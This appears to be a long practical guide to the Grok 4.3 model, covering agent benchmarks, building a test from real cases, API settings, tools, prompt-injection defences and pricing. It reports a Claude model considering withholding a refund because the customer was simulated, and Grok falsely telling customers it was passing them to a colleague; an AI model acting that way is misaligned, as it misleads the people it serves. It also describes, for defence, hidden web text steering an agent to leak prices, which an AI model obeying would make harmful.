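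### A year of running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2* tests whether an agent can keep a small business going for a simulated year. Andon Labs, which created it, gives the model a vending machine, a bank balance and an email account. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, order stock, fill the machine, set prices for customers and pay daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers ask for refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a good strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

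No single step is difficult, but a run is long. In *Vending-Bench*, the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson (2026) put it at about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other agent tests on his chart. If a model forgets an unpaid order or lets the stock run out, the mistake will still affect its results months later.

Andon Labs reported that Grok 4.3 had got worse at this kind of work. The company joked that the model had "narcolepsy problems" because it would sleep for several days in a row instead of acting. An agent that sleeps through a delivery problem loses sales every day while still paying fees. The Decoder quoted the remark but gave no final balance, so its article doesn't show how much money the fault cost.

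Grok isn't the only model whose newer version did worse on this test. Petersson said that Claude Opus 4.8 had earned less than Opus 4.7. The team was so surprised that they first suspected a fault in the test. He linked the drop to Anthropic's decision to remove the part of training meant to teach business skills. A new version can be better at most things and still lose an ability that a particular customer relies on.

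The test has limits. Andon Labs gives every model the same simple tools and instructions, and its founders accept in Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality* that these may suit some models better than others. Some models also notice that the business isn't real. In one run, Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a customer's refund because the customer was simulated.

Grok 4.3's inactivity in the vending business can be reconciled with its large gain on GDPval-AA, because every GDPval-AA task comes with instructions, while nobody tells the model when to reorder stock. A buyer who wants Grok 4.3 to monitor a stockroom or an inbox should have another program run it at fixed times and list what is due, rather than rely on it to decide when to act.

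### Building a test from real work

Fifty or sixty cases from a buyer's own files will usually be a better guide than any of these rankings. For example, a regional lender that wants Grok to find the early repayment terms in loan agreements could pull 60 agreements from the past year, remove the customers' names, and have staff who know the agreements write down the right answers before anyone runs a model. Most of the agreements should be ordinary, but some should be ones that caused trouble at the time, and a few should have no early repayment clause, to test whether the model invents one.

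Each model should get the same documents and instructions, at the settings the lender would use. Vals AI ran Grok 4.3 at high reasoning effort, so its scores may overstate performance for someone who plans to save money with a lower setting. Running every case three times is worthwhile because a single run would probably hide the problem if a model finds the clause twice and misses it once.

The person marking the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them. If another AI model does the marking, a member of staff should check a sample and anything doubtful. Vals AI similarly passes uncertain grades to human reviewers for its customers, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. The lender should also be ready to correct its answer key. When Vals AI checked the first version of CaseLaw, it found that models had sometimes given better answers than the official ones.

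To compare two models, the lender can set aside every case that both got right or both got wrong. Suppose 12 cases remain, and Grok was right on nine of them. A tossed coin gives nine or more heads out of 12 about 7 per cent of the time, so Grok's lead could be luck. Ten or more heads come up about 2 per cent of the time. If the result is close, the lender can add more cases or choose the cheaper model.

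Testing 60 agreements is not enough to rule out rare but serious mistakes. A model that makes none in 60 could still have a true serious error rate as high as 5 per cent. For a lender that handles thousands of loans a year, that rate would mean many serious mistakes, so staff should keep checking some of the answers after the system goes live.

The totals can mislead, so somebody also has to read what the model wrote. In *grok-4.3 for customer support agents*, the vendor Adelante tested Grok 4.3 on customer support and counted three unsafe actions in 18 trick cases. When it read the conversations, it found that the company policy used in the test allowed most of those actions. It also found that Grok sometimes told customers it was passing them to a colleague and then didn't do it. A marker who sees only Grok's message would probably count such a case as a success.

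Past incidents make especially good test cases. Andon Labs also runs radio stations with AI presenters, and a Gemini model presenting on one of them played a marching song of the Nazi-era German army at a listener's request. The company then replayed the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash played it about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. A shop could run the same kind of test with an email that once led an employee to give an improper refund.

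A test of an agent that works unattended has to include time when nothing happens. The shop could simulate two quiet weeks, with a delivery to chase on the fourth day and an invoice due on the tenth, and count how many of these jobs the agent does without a reminder. It should keep the cases and rerun them each time before it changes models, since Grok 4.3's successors haven't been better at everything.

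## Setting up a request and using the built-in tools

Artificial Analysis and Vals AI got their best-known results for Grok 4.3 at high reasoning effort. Requests that don't set a level default to low effort, which is faster but will probably do worse on hard questions.

### A basic request

To use xAI's own API, a developer creates an account in the company's console, buys credit and generates a secret key. xAI recommends treating the key like a password, which means keeping it out of the program's code and not sharing it between colleagues. The request itself can be very short. This one sorts an email from a customer:

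```json
{
  "model": "grok-4.3",
  "reasoning": {"effort": "low"},
  "input": "Is this email a complaint, a return or a question? My kettle arrived without a lid."
}
```

The reply contains the answer and a token count.

The input can also be a list of messages. A *system message* contains standing instructions, such as the shop's returns policy, and a *user message* contains the customer's question. A request doesn't automatically include earlier messages, so in a longer conversation the program has to send them again or give the ID of the previous response, an option listed in xAI's *Inference API*. xAI stores requests and responses, including any customers' emails in them, for 30 days to check for abuse, and says it doesn't train its models on them without permission.

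xAI accepts requests in two formats that OpenAI designed, Chat Completions and the newer Responses API. Apidog told readers in May that only OpenAI offered the second, but xAI had opened its own version on 15 September 2025. The Responses API is the better choice for a new project because it works with xAI's server-side tools. A program written for OpenAI's models often needs only a new address, key and model name.

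The model is called "grok-4.3" at xAI, "xai.grok-4.3" at Amazon and Oracle, and "x-ai/grok-4.3" at the reseller OpenRouter. According to Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, xAI's plain names point to the latest stable version of a model, while names ending in a date point to a fixed version. A fixed version, where xAI offers one, is safer for tests that a company wants to repeat.

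Strands Agents also reports that xAI silently redirects requests for retired models such as Grok 4 to Grok 4.3 or to a coding model. Apidog had expected those requests to fail. A company with an old program may therefore be using Grok 4.3 without knowing it.

Most requests need only a few settings:

| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | How much the model reasons before it answers | Low |
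| Temperature | How much the answers vary from run to run | 0.7 |
| Output limit | The most tokens the model can generate | 131,072 |
| Maximum turns | How many rounds of tool use the model gets | A cap that xAI doesn't specify |

The defaults for temperature and output limit come from AWS and apply to Amazon's version, so they may differ elsewhere.

Vercel warns that reasoning tokens count towards the output limit. If a developer sets the limit at 500 tokens to keep answers short, the model may use most of them on reasoning and stop in the middle of a sentence. It is better to ask for a short answer in the instructions and leave the limit high. xAI also returns an error if a request to a reasoning model includes a stop sequence or a penalty for repeated words, which code from older projects may contain.

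### Whether Grok 4.3 always reasons

Grok 4.3 reasons by default, but a developer can turn this off by setting the effort to "none". According to xAI's *Reasoning*, the model then generates no reasoning tokens. Much of the launch coverage called reasoning "always on", and so does Amazon's model card, though the card also explains how to disable it.

Outside measurements support xAI's account. With reasoning off, the wait before an answer drops to about a second and the Intelligence Index score falls from 53 to 31. These changes would be smaller if the model reasoned regardless of the setting. Users can confirm that reasoning is off by checking the reply's reasoning token count, which should be zero.

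The phrase "always on" may have come from a change in how xAI sells its models. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions, and Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models* says that Grok reasoning models don't accept an effort setting, using Grok 4.1 Fast as its example. Grok 4.3 is instead a single model that reasons by default.

The default level is currently low, according to xAI, AWS and OpenRouter's *xAI*, though Apidog gave it as medium in May. Developers can avoid relying on the default by setting the level in every request, but they should check that their software passes it on. Vercel's kit for xAI models sometimes used to send "low" when the developer had chosen "medium", according to the release note *github vercel/ai @ai-sdk/xai@4.0.0-canary.61*.

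### What to expect at each level

The waits in this table are the times until the first word of the answer, from two sets of measurements by Artificial Analysis. xAI suggested the uses.

| Effort | Suggested use | Wait | Score on index 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simple requests that need an instant reply | 1.0 to 1.3 seconds | 31 |
| Low | General agent work and tool calls | 5.7 to 6.1 seconds | – |
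| Medium | Complex data analysis and long documents | 9.2 to 10.2 seconds | – |
| High | Hard mathematics and logic with many steps | 13.4 to 15.4 seconds | 53 |

The reported scores cover only the two ends of the scale. Someone using the default can expect a result between 31 and 53, but not necessarily the midpoint of 42. A little reasoning might bring most of the gain, or the hardest tests might need nearly the full amount of reasoning.

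The effect will also vary with the work. A law firm that chose Grok 4.3 for its CaseLaw score should start at high, the setting used to get that score. It can then run the same test cases at low to see whether the answers get worse.

Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 default to a high reasoning level, according to the November version of xAI's *Reasoning*. A program that never set the level would go from low to high when its owner switched from Grok 4.3 to one of these models, with longer waits and more reasoning tokens on the bill.

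### Answers in a fixed format

For structured outputs, the developer supplies a *schema*, a description of the fields and the type of value each one takes. A schema for invoices might have fields for a supplier's name, a date, a currency from a list of three, and an amount of zero or more. For most schema features, xAI guarantees that the answer will match.

The guarantee covers only the format, so the facts can still be wrong. In an example from xAI's *Structured Outputs*, an invoice lists a supplier in Springfield, IL 62704. The schema has fields for street, city, postal code and country but none for the state, and the sample answer puts "IL", for Illinois, in the country field. This matches the schema, which requires only text there. But IL is also the international country code for Israel, so a shipping program that used those codes would treat the address as Israeli.

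The developer could prevent this by adding a field for the state and limiting the country to a list. Allowing a field to be empty also helps, because a model that must fill in a delivery date may invent one when the invoice has none. The program can check some facts itself. For example, it can add up the five items at $10 and two at $15 on the same invoice and confirm that they match the stated total of $80.

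xAI accepts some rules that it doesn't guarantee to enforce. One kind is a conditional rule, such as requiring a tax number only if the currency is euros. The developer's program should check those after the answer arrives.

### The server-side tools

Grok 4.3's knowledge ends in December 2025, according to Oracle. It needs tools for anything more recent, and for anything that was never public. xAI offers five main ones, all of which came out about six months before the model:

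| Tool | What the model can do with it | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Search the web and open pages | 15 October 2025 |
| X search | Find posts, threads and users on X | 15 October 2025 |
| Code execution | Write and run Python programs | 15 October 2025 |
| Collections search | Search documents the developer has uploaded | 7 November 2025 |
| Remote MCP tools | Use tools on another organisation's server | 7 November 2025 |

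The developer lists the permitted tools in the request, and the model chooses which to use and how often.

**Web search** lets the model see lists of results, open pages, and look for text within them. A developer can limit it to five websites or exclude up to five, but can't do both in one request, according to xAI's *Web Search*. In May 2026 xAI added an option to search for images.

**X search** can look for exact words or for posts with a similar meaning. It can also find users and fetch whole threads. Developers can restrict it to certain accounts and dates. According to xAI's *X Search*, xAI ignores dates that aren't in the form 2026-06-01, so a search meant to cover one week could cover several years. The restrictions also don't apply when the model fetches a thread, so if a bank allows only posts from its regulator's account, replies from strangers can still come in.

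**Code execution** runs Python on xAI's machines, with common packages for statistics and charts. It is useful for anything with more than a few numbers, since language models can make mistakes in long calculations. According to xAI's *Code Execution Tool*, the code can't reach the internet, and nothing it stores lasts until the next request. Any figures it needs must therefore already be in the conversation.

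**Collections search** finds passages by meaning in a permanent store of documents, which can include PDFs, text files and tables. For example, a search for "ending the contract early" can find a clause headed "Termination". For a single document, a developer can attach the file to a message instead, as xAI's *Collections* explains. The tool's name is "collections_search" in xAI's software kit and "file_search" in the Responses API.

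**Remote MCP tools** use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software, such as a booking system or a customer database. The developer provides the server's address and, if necessary, a password or token, and xAI makes the connection. Unless the developer specifies which tools are allowed, the model can use every tool on the server, including those that change or delete data.

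A company that doesn't want to open its systems to xAI can instead use function calling, in which its own program looks things up for the model. Developers can combine these functions with xAI's tools.

Companies that buy Grok 4.3 through Amazon should expect to use only their own functions. AWS lists client-side tools but none of xAI's server-side tools, so a customer who needs web search would have to supply it.

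### A worked example

Suppose a furniture maker has a contract to buy timber at £412 per cubic metre. A manager asks whether the price should have changed, and by how much. To answer, Grok needs the contract, a current figure from the web and a calculation. The company has uploaded its contracts to a collection, and its program sends the question with collections search, web search and code execution switched on.

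1. The model works out that it needs the pricing clause and writes a search query. xAI searches the collection and gives the model the passages it finds. The clause says that the price follows an official timber index if the index moves more than 10 per cent from its level at signing, which was 182.4.
2. The model now knows which index to look for. It searches the web, opens the statistics office's page and finds the latest figure, 163.1.
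3. The model writes a short Python program, and xAI runs it. The index has fallen by 10.6 per cent, which is over the threshold, and the new price is £412 × 163.1 / 182.4 = £368.41.
4. The model has everything it needs, so it makes no more tool calls. It writes the answer, and xAI returns it with links to the contract and the web page.

Each round of reasoning and tool use is a *turn*. The model can make several calls in one turn if they don't depend on each other. Here it had to read the contract first to identify which index to look up.

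The request ends when the model gives a final answer instead of calling another tool, or when it reaches the maximum number of turns. At that limit, the model has to answer with the information it has, according to xAI's *Tool Usage Details*. With a limit of one turn, Grok would have had the clause but no current index figure. A good answer would state that the figure is missing, but the model might guess it.

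By default, the company's program receives the answer, the links and a record of the tool calls, but not the text that the tools returned. It can request most of that text using settings described in xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests*. The manager could then see the exact clause behind the £368.41.

In practice, a model can run many similar searches to answer one question. In a sample from xAI's *Collections Search Tool*, an earlier Grok model had to find Tesla's total production for 2024 and 2025 from two company filings. It searched 13 times, apparently over eight turns, and many of the queries reworded earlier ones. Each turn sends the whole conversation through the model again, so the input totaled 383,265 tokens, compared with fewer than 5,000 for the reasoning and answer together.

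The answer was 2,993,443 vehicles. This total is less exact than it looks, because the model added a precise figure for 2024 to an approximate one, 1,220,000, for the first nine months of 2025. It didn't use Python for the sum, although xAI had enabled it. A manager who needs to rely on such a total should ask the model which of its inputs are estimates.

### Long conversations

Grok 4.3 accepts up to one million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages by Artificial Analysis's estimate. That is half the two million Google Cloud lists for Grok 4.20, although Apidog presented it as an increase from 256,000. A company whose Grok 4.20 requests exceed one million tokens would have to shorten them before moving to Grok 4.3.

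An agent can fill the context window faster than expected because the web pages and documents it reads stay in the conversation. Long requests are also slower, and xAI charges a higher rate above 200,000 tokens.

xAI introduced *compaction* on 29 May 2026. The developer sends a conversation to xAI, which replaces it with a much shorter version for later requests. According to xAI's *Context Compaction*, the shorter version keeps the system message, attached files and earlier reasoning, condenses the messages, and drops long tool results. In xAI's sample, 45 messages totalling 12,000 tokens become an 800-token record.

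xAI encrypts the short version, so the developer can't check what it contains. If an agent read a price on a web page 40 messages ago, the exact figure may be gone. It is sensible to keep a copy of the full conversation and to repeat important figures in the first message after compaction.

Developers also have to compact a conversation before it exceeds the limit, because xAI can't compact it after that and they would have to cut or split it by hand. A simple approach is to compact whenever the conversation passes a fixed size, such as 150,000 tokens, which also keeps requests below the size at which the higher rate applies.

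### Spreadsheets, slides, PDFs and video

Making finished spreadsheets, slides and PDFs appears to be a feature of the Grok app. Codersera places it in SuperGrok Heavy, a $300-a-month subscription, and xAI's log of API changes lists no tool for making documents. A buyer who wants the feature can check with xAI which plans include it.

Models in the GDPval-AA test produce finished files with tools that Artificial Analysis supplies. The result can therefore mislead a company using the API, which has to build similar tools itself. For a monthly sales report, Grok could return the figures and comments in a fixed format, and the company's program could put them into a spreadsheet template. This takes more work at the start, but every report has the same layout and uses the company's own formulas.

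The Grok 4.3 API almost certainly doesn't accept video. Apidog published sample code for it, but AWS marks video as unsupported, and OpenRouter and Artificial Analysis list only text and images. The confusion may come from X search, which has an option for the model to watch videos in the posts it finds. That option doesn't help someone who has their own video file. An insurer with a clip of a damaged car could extract a few still images and send those, though it would lose the sound and some of the movement.

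### What can go wrong

An agent that can't find something may keep searching for it. The usual signs are a series of nearly identical queries and an input count that grows much faster than the answer. xAI reports attempted and successful tool calls separately, and a large gap between them points to broken links or badly formed requests. xAI recommends setting the maximum number of turns to one or two for a quick lookup, three to five for ordinary research, and ten or more for deep research.

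Developers who use their own functions also need to limit the number of rounds in their own program. One of xAI's code samples runs such a function in a loop that ends only when the model stops calling it, so anyone who copies the sample should add a limit. A limit won't help with the inactivity that Andon Labs saw in its vending machine test.

Poor sources are harder to notice, because a wrong figure from a weak website looks the same as a right one. If the answer should come from a few known sources, such as a regulator and a statistics office, the developer can limit web search to their websites. Otherwise someone should open some of the links, since the model may have consulted a page that doesn't support the claim. For company documents, the program can ask Grok to quote the sentence behind each figure and then check that the sentence appears in the passages xAI found.

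Long waits are normal for agents. At launch, Vals AI measured an average of 584 seconds per test, nearly ten minutes, on its index at high effort. Artificial Analysis measured about 15 seconds before a single answer began. A ten-minute wait is too long for a customer in a shop's chat window, but it hardly matters for a report that someone will read the next morning.

Many programs cancel a request after a minute or two, which is too soon for a long job, so xAI's samples for Grok 4.3 allow an hour. A shorter limit makes sense for a narrow task. Nous Research's *X (Twitter) Search* describes an agent program that allows three minutes for each X search and then tries twice more. xAI recommends *streaming* for work with tools. Streaming sends each step to the program as it happens, so a user can see that the model is still working. For jobs that can wait, xAI has a cheaper batch service that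 usually returns results within 24 hours.

The most serious risk comes from instructions hidden in the text the model reads. In the timber example, someone could put invisible text on a web page telling AI models to open a certain address and add any prices they have access to to the end of it. If Grok followed these instructions, the owner of that address would learn what the furniture maker pays. The manager might not notice, because the answer about the contract could still be correct. The record of tool calls would show that the model opened the address, so a program should raise an alarm if the model opens a page unrelated to the question.

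A system message telling Grok to ignore instructions in web pages may help, but it isn't reliable enough to protect anything valuable. Limiting web search to trusted sites is stronger, because xAI applies the limit to the pages the model opens as well as to its searches, but a trusted site can still carry comments from strangers. The furniture maker could also split the job into two requests, one that reads the contract without web access and one that looks up the index without seeing the contract. The company's program could then do the calculation.

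Tools that can act need more care than tools that only read, because a hidden instruction in a customer's email could lead an agent to issue a refund or delete a record. OpenAI has an approval step for remote tools and recommends it when they handle sensitive data, but xAI's *Remote MCP Tools* says that xAI's API doesn't support that setting. Developers using xAI should therefore allow only remote tools that read data, and set up refunds and deletions as functions in the company's own program, which can require staff approval before carrying them out.

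## Working out what a task costs

xAI charges three rates for Grok 4.3's tokens. *Input* is everything the developer's program sends, and *output* is everything the model generates, including its reasoning. *Cached input* is text from a recent request that xAI can reuse without processing it again, such as a returns policy at the start of every message. xAI's *Pricing* puts a million tokens at $1.25 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $2.50 for output. Those were also the launch prices, and they still applied on 10 October 2026, when xAI last updated the list.

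Grok 4.20 originally cost $2 for input and $6 for output, according to Vals AI. In its launch headline, Artificial Analysis rounded the cuts to 40 and 60 per cent. The exact figures are slightly lower:

- Input: (2.00 − 1.25) / 2.00 = 37.5 per cent
- Output: (6.00 − 2.50) / 6.00 = 58.3 per cent

The cached rate probably didn't fall. *Grok 4.20 Beta 0309 Reasoning*, a listing on the price comparison site CloudPrice, already gave it as $0.20.

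| Price per million tokens | Grok 4.20, original price | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.3, prompts of 200,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.00 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Output | $6.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |

xAI has since reduced Grok 4.20 to the same rates as Grok 4.3, so the savings in the examples below are relative to the older model's original price. The cost of any request is:

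cost = (new input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate) / 1,000,000 + tool fees

### The charges that are easy to miss

**Reasoning tokens** can make up nearly the whole bill. A developer posted the token counts from one xAI request on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Return inference cost in cost_in_usd_ticks*. The model generated 594 reasoning tokens before a four-token answer, and the request cost $0.00155. The post doesn't name the model, but the total matches Grok 4.3's rates exactly if all 598 tokens count as output. An estimate that left out the reasoning tokens would have been about $0.00006, or one twenty-fourth of the actual cost.

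**Long prompts** cost twice as much per token. Once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, about 300 A4 pages, xAI applies the higher rates to the whole request, not just the part above the threshold. A prompt of 199,000 tokens costs $0.25 and one of 201,000 costs $0.50, so removing a few pages of appendices can halve the bill. A 400-page credit agreement would cost about $0.67 to read in one request, or $0.33 in two requests of 200 pages each. Splitting it is risky if a clause in one half depends on a definition in the other.

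**Tool fees** come on top of the tokens:

| Tool | Fee in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Web search | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| Code execution | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| Search in attached files | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| Collections search | $2.50 per 1,000 calls |
| X search | $5 per 1,000 posts and $10 per 1,000 user profiles |
| Remote MCP tools | None |

The text that a tool returns also becomes input, so even a tool without a fee adds to the bill.

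X search can cost much more than the table suggests, because xAI charges for every post a search returns, including any posts that the results quote or reply to. Ten X searches cost $1 in total if each returns 20 posts, while ten web searches cost $0.05. In November 2025, xAI capped the price of its tools at $5 per 1,000 successful calls. It didn't record the later switch to per-post charges in its log, so developers with old estimates for X search should redo them.

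**Batch and priority rates** depend on how soon the developer needs the answer. The batch service takes 20 per cent off the price of every type of token. Priority processing, which xAI introduced on 15 June 2026, doubles token prices for a faster response. xAI charges the higher rate only if the reply confirms that the request received priority. Both adjustments apply to tokens, so tool fees presumably stay the same.

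Amazon's standard rates match xAI's. It charges 1.75 times those rates for priority service and half for "flex" service, which is for customers who can wait. A company that needs none of xAI's server-side tools gets a bigger discount from flex than from xAI's batch service.

Blocked requests can cost more than successful ones. If xAI's system catches a breach of its usage rules before the model starts generating, a request through the Responses API costs $0.05. That equals the price of 20,000 output tokens, far more than a typical customer question costs. A shop with a public chat window would pay $50 if visitors sent 1,000 messages that were blocked before generation. If the system catches the breach later, the developer pays for the tokens as usual. Since 25 September, developers have been able to attach an anonymous user code to each request, which helps them identify who is responsible.

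**Storage** matters only for large archives. xAI charges $0.10 a day for each gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) in a collection, so a two-gibibyte collection costs $73 a year even if nobody searches it.

### Why the index bill fell by only 20 per cent

Artificial Analysis reported that running the Intelligence Index cost $395 with Grok 4.3, around 20 per cent less than with Grok 4.20, which would therefore have cost about $494. A buyer who had seen the price cuts might have expected the cost to fall by 40 per cent or more.

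Part of the explanation is that Grok 4.3 generated about 44 per cent more output tokens on the same tests:

1. For every token from Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 generated 1.44.
2. Each one cost 2.50 / 6.00 ≈ 0.417 times as much.
3. 1.44 × 0.417 ≈ 0.60

The output part of the bill therefore fell by 40 per cent instead of 58.

This still leaves half of the gap unexplained. If both models had processed the same amount of input, the input cost would have fallen by 37.5 per cent, and the total by between 37.5 and 40 per cent. The reported fall was only about 20 per cent, so either Grok 4.3 used more input as well or the bill included some other cost.

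Artificial Analysis's launch report doesn't give input token counts or break down the $395. If half of Grok 4.20's bill, or $247, was for output, that part would have fallen to $148 with Grok 4.3, leaving $247 for input, the same as before. Because input is 37.5 per cent cheaper, $247 buys 60 per cent more of it. The increase depends on the assumed split, but it must be at least 28 per cent if tokens were the only cost.

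The agent tests are the most likely source of the extra input, since every extra turn sends the whole conversation through the model again. Grok 4.3 improved most on GDPval-AA, and it may have done so partly by working for longer. Caching is a less likely explanation, because Artificial Analysis began to account for cached input in its cost figures only in June, which suggests that it calculated the April figures with all input at the full rate.

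Price comparisons often leave out how many tokens a model needs for a job. One example is Artificial Analysis' *blended price*, which assumes seven cached input tokens and two new ones for every output token. For Grok 4.3 this comes to $0.64 per million tokens, 44 per cent less than the $1.14 for Grok 4.20 at its original price. The firm's newer *cost per task* includes the number of tokens used. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* points out that a model with longer answers or more reasoning costs more per task even at identical token prices.

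### Three worked examples

A lender sends the model a 50,000-token loan agreement, about 75 pages, and the model generates 2,000 tokens in total.

| | Grok 4.20, original price | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 input tokens | $0.1000 | $0.0625 |
| 2,000 output tokens | $0.0120 | $0.0050 |
| Total | $0.1120 | $0.0675 |

Grok 4.3 is 40 per cent cheaper here. Most of the cost is for reading the document, so the large cut in the output price makes little difference. If the lender asks a second question about the same agreement and all 50,000 tokens come from the cache, the cost falls to $0.015. It is therefore cheaper to ask all the questions about one agreement before moving on to the next. Caching usually works only on text at the start of a request, so the agreement should come first and the question last.

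**A short question that needs a lot of reasoning.** An engineer asks a hard one-paragraph question. The table leaves out the cost of the question itself, which is about a hundredth of a cent.

| | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, original price | 10,000 | $0.060 |
| Grok 4.3, same amount of output | 10,000 | $0.025 |
| Grok 4.3, 44 per cent more output | 14,400 | $0.036 |

If both models generate the same amount of output, Grok 4.3 costs 58 per cent less than Grok 4.20 did in March. The saving falls to 40 per cent if Grok 4.3 generates 44 per cent more output, as Artificial Analysis measured. To cost as much as Grok 4.20 did, it would have to generate 24,000 tokens, 2.4 times as many as the older model. The 44 per cent is an average over difficult tests at high reasoning effort, and the figure for simple customer emails could be quite different.

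Suppose an agent makes ten web searches, reads 80,000 tokens of input over all its turns, half of them from the cache, and generates 4,000 tokens of output.

| | Grok 4.20, original price | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 new input tokens | $0.080 | $0.050 |
| 40,000 cached input tokens | $0.008 | $0.008 |
| 4,000 output tokens | $0.024 | $0.010 |
| Ten web searches | $0.050 | $0.050 |
| Total | $0.162 | $0.118 |

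The saving is only 27 per cent because the search fees and the cached rate are the same for both models. The $0.05 for searches would pay for 20,000 output tokens on Grok 4.3, five times as many as the agent generated. Making fewer searches would therefore reduce the bill more than shortening the answers, which would save very little.

For agents that read a lot, input tokens cost more than search fees. At current rates, the 13 searches in xAI's Tesla example would cost about $0.03. The 383,265 input tokens would cost $0.48 without caching, or $0.08 if all of them were cached. xAI doesn't specify in its price list whether the 200,000-token threshold applies to each of an agent's turns or to the total. If it applies to the total, the token costs in this example would double.

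### Checking the estimate against xAI's figure

Since 30 April 2026, the day Grok 4.3 reached the API, every reply has included the exact cost of the request. The figure is in a field called "cost_in_usd_ticks", and xAI's *Cost Tracking* explains that a dollar is 10,000,000,000 ticks. For the three examples above, a developer should see the following:

| Example on Grok 4.3 | Estimate | Expected figure in ticks |
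|---|---|---|
| Loan agreement | $0.0675 | 675,000,000 |
| Hard question, 14,400 output tokens | $0.036 | 360,000,000 |
| Agent with ten searches | $0.118 | 1,180,000,000 |

The figure includes cache discounts and tool fees, and a request returns a single total even if the model makes many tool calls. Each figure covers only one request, so for a conversation of ten requests the program has to add up ten figures.

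A real bill shows how well the formula works. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* is a page from an internet infrastructure company that passes requests on to xAI. It includes a full reply from 2 May 2026 to a question about the week's news on xAI. The model was a version of Grok 4.20 in which several agents work at once, but the cost fits Grok 4.3's rates:

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
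| New input tokens | 55,093 | $0.06886625 |
| Cached input tokens | 43,072 | $0.00861440 |
| Output tokens, including 7,740 for reasoning | 8,087 | $0.02021750 |
| Web search calls | 21 | $0.10500000 |
| Total | | $0.20269815 |

xAI's own figure was 2,026,981,500 ticks, which is exactly the same amount. More than half of it was for web searches. The reply listed only five tool calls, one of which opened a page, while the usage data counted 21. The other agents probably made the rest. A developer who estimated the fees from the visible list would have been $0.08 short, so it is safer to use the count in the usage data.

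If an estimate doesn't match xAI's figure, the reasoning tokens are the first thing to check. The Responses API includes them in the output total. In the forum post, which used the older Chat Completions field names, they were listed separately from the four answer tokens and had to be added. If the estimate is too high, it is usually because some input came from the cache. If it is half the true cost, the prompt was probably over the threshold or the request used priority processing.

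Vercel's kit for xAI models doesn't pass the figure on, and a program that streams replies through OpenAI's software has to request usage data, which arrives at the end of the stream. For batch jobs, xAI gives the cost of each request and a breakdown for the whole batch.

The best basis for a budget is the average of these figures over a set of real test cases. The lender would make 180 requests to test 60 loan agreements three times each, which would cost about $12 at $0.0675 per request. It should also look at the most expensive cases, because one agent that keeps repeating a search can cost as much as dozens of normal requests.

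### Grok 4.20 at its current price

xAI has since cut the older model's price, which changes the comparison for someone choosing between the two now. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2* lists the older model at $1.25 for input and $2.50 for output, as does xAI's price list. xAI seems to have made the cut around Grok 4.3's launch, since the Cloudflare request was already at the lower rates two days later.

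At equal rates, the model that uses fewer tokens is cheaper, and Grok 4.20 used fewer on Artificial Analysis's tests. The engineer's question would now cost $0.025 with Grok 4.20 and $0.036 with Grok 4.3. The cost of running the index with Grok 4.20 would fall from about $494 to between $206 and $309, depending on how much of the $494 was for output. The cost with Grok 4.3 is $395.

Grok 4.3 costs more to use, but it does much better at office tasks and at reading legal documents. For practical coding, where Vals AI found no improvement, a company may get the same results for less money from Grok 4.20, or it could try Grok 4.3 at a lower reasoning effort.

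## Judging whether the price advantage lasts

Grok 4.3's low price is useful only while xAI keeps selling the model and no rival sells a better one for less. xAI can withdraw a cheap model suddenly. In May 2026, it retired eight older models fifteen days after Grok 4.3 reached the API.

### The retirements of 15 May

The eight models were Grok 3, Grok 4, two versions each of Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast, the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, and an image model. According to Model Radar's *Your LLM provider will deprecate your model*, xAI emailed customers around 6 May, giving them about nine days' notice. The email warned that requests to the old models would "no longer work".

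xAI then changed the plan. A later update to its documentation introduced a redirect, as *LLM providers are retiring models faster than you can migrate* pointed out. Under xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, the old names keep working, but another model answers and the customer pays that model's rates. For most of the text models the replacement is Grok 4.3.

Prices rose sharply for some customers and fell for others. The old prices below are launch prices from The AI Track's *xAI Launches Grok 4.1 Fast* and the blog of Willison, an independent AI researcher.

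| Retired model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Reasoning effort after the redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast | $0.20 to $1.25 (6.25 times as much) | $0.50 to $2.50 (5 times as much) | Low, or none for the non-reasoning versions |
| Grok 4 | $3.00 to $1.25 (58% less) | $15.00 to $2.50 (83% less) | Low |

A shop using the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast to sort 300,000 emails a month would have seen its monthly bill rise from $75 to $450 without changing any code, assuming each email took 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output. A lender still using Grok 4 to read 50,000-token loan agreements would have paid about $0.07 for each instead of $0.18. However, the lender would also have moved to low reasoning effort, and Grok 4.3 got its best results on legal documents at high effort.

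Sources disagree about which model replaced Grok Code Fast 1. FlareCanary, in *xAI retired 8 Grok models on May 15*, reported that requests for the old model went to Grok 4.3 at Grok 4.3's prices. According to xAI's guide, last updated on 20 May, they go to Grok Build 0.1, a coding model that costs $1 for input and $2 for output. Both may be right. xAI's log dates the arrival of Grok Build 0.1 to 19 May, so requests probably went to Grok 4.3 for the first few days.

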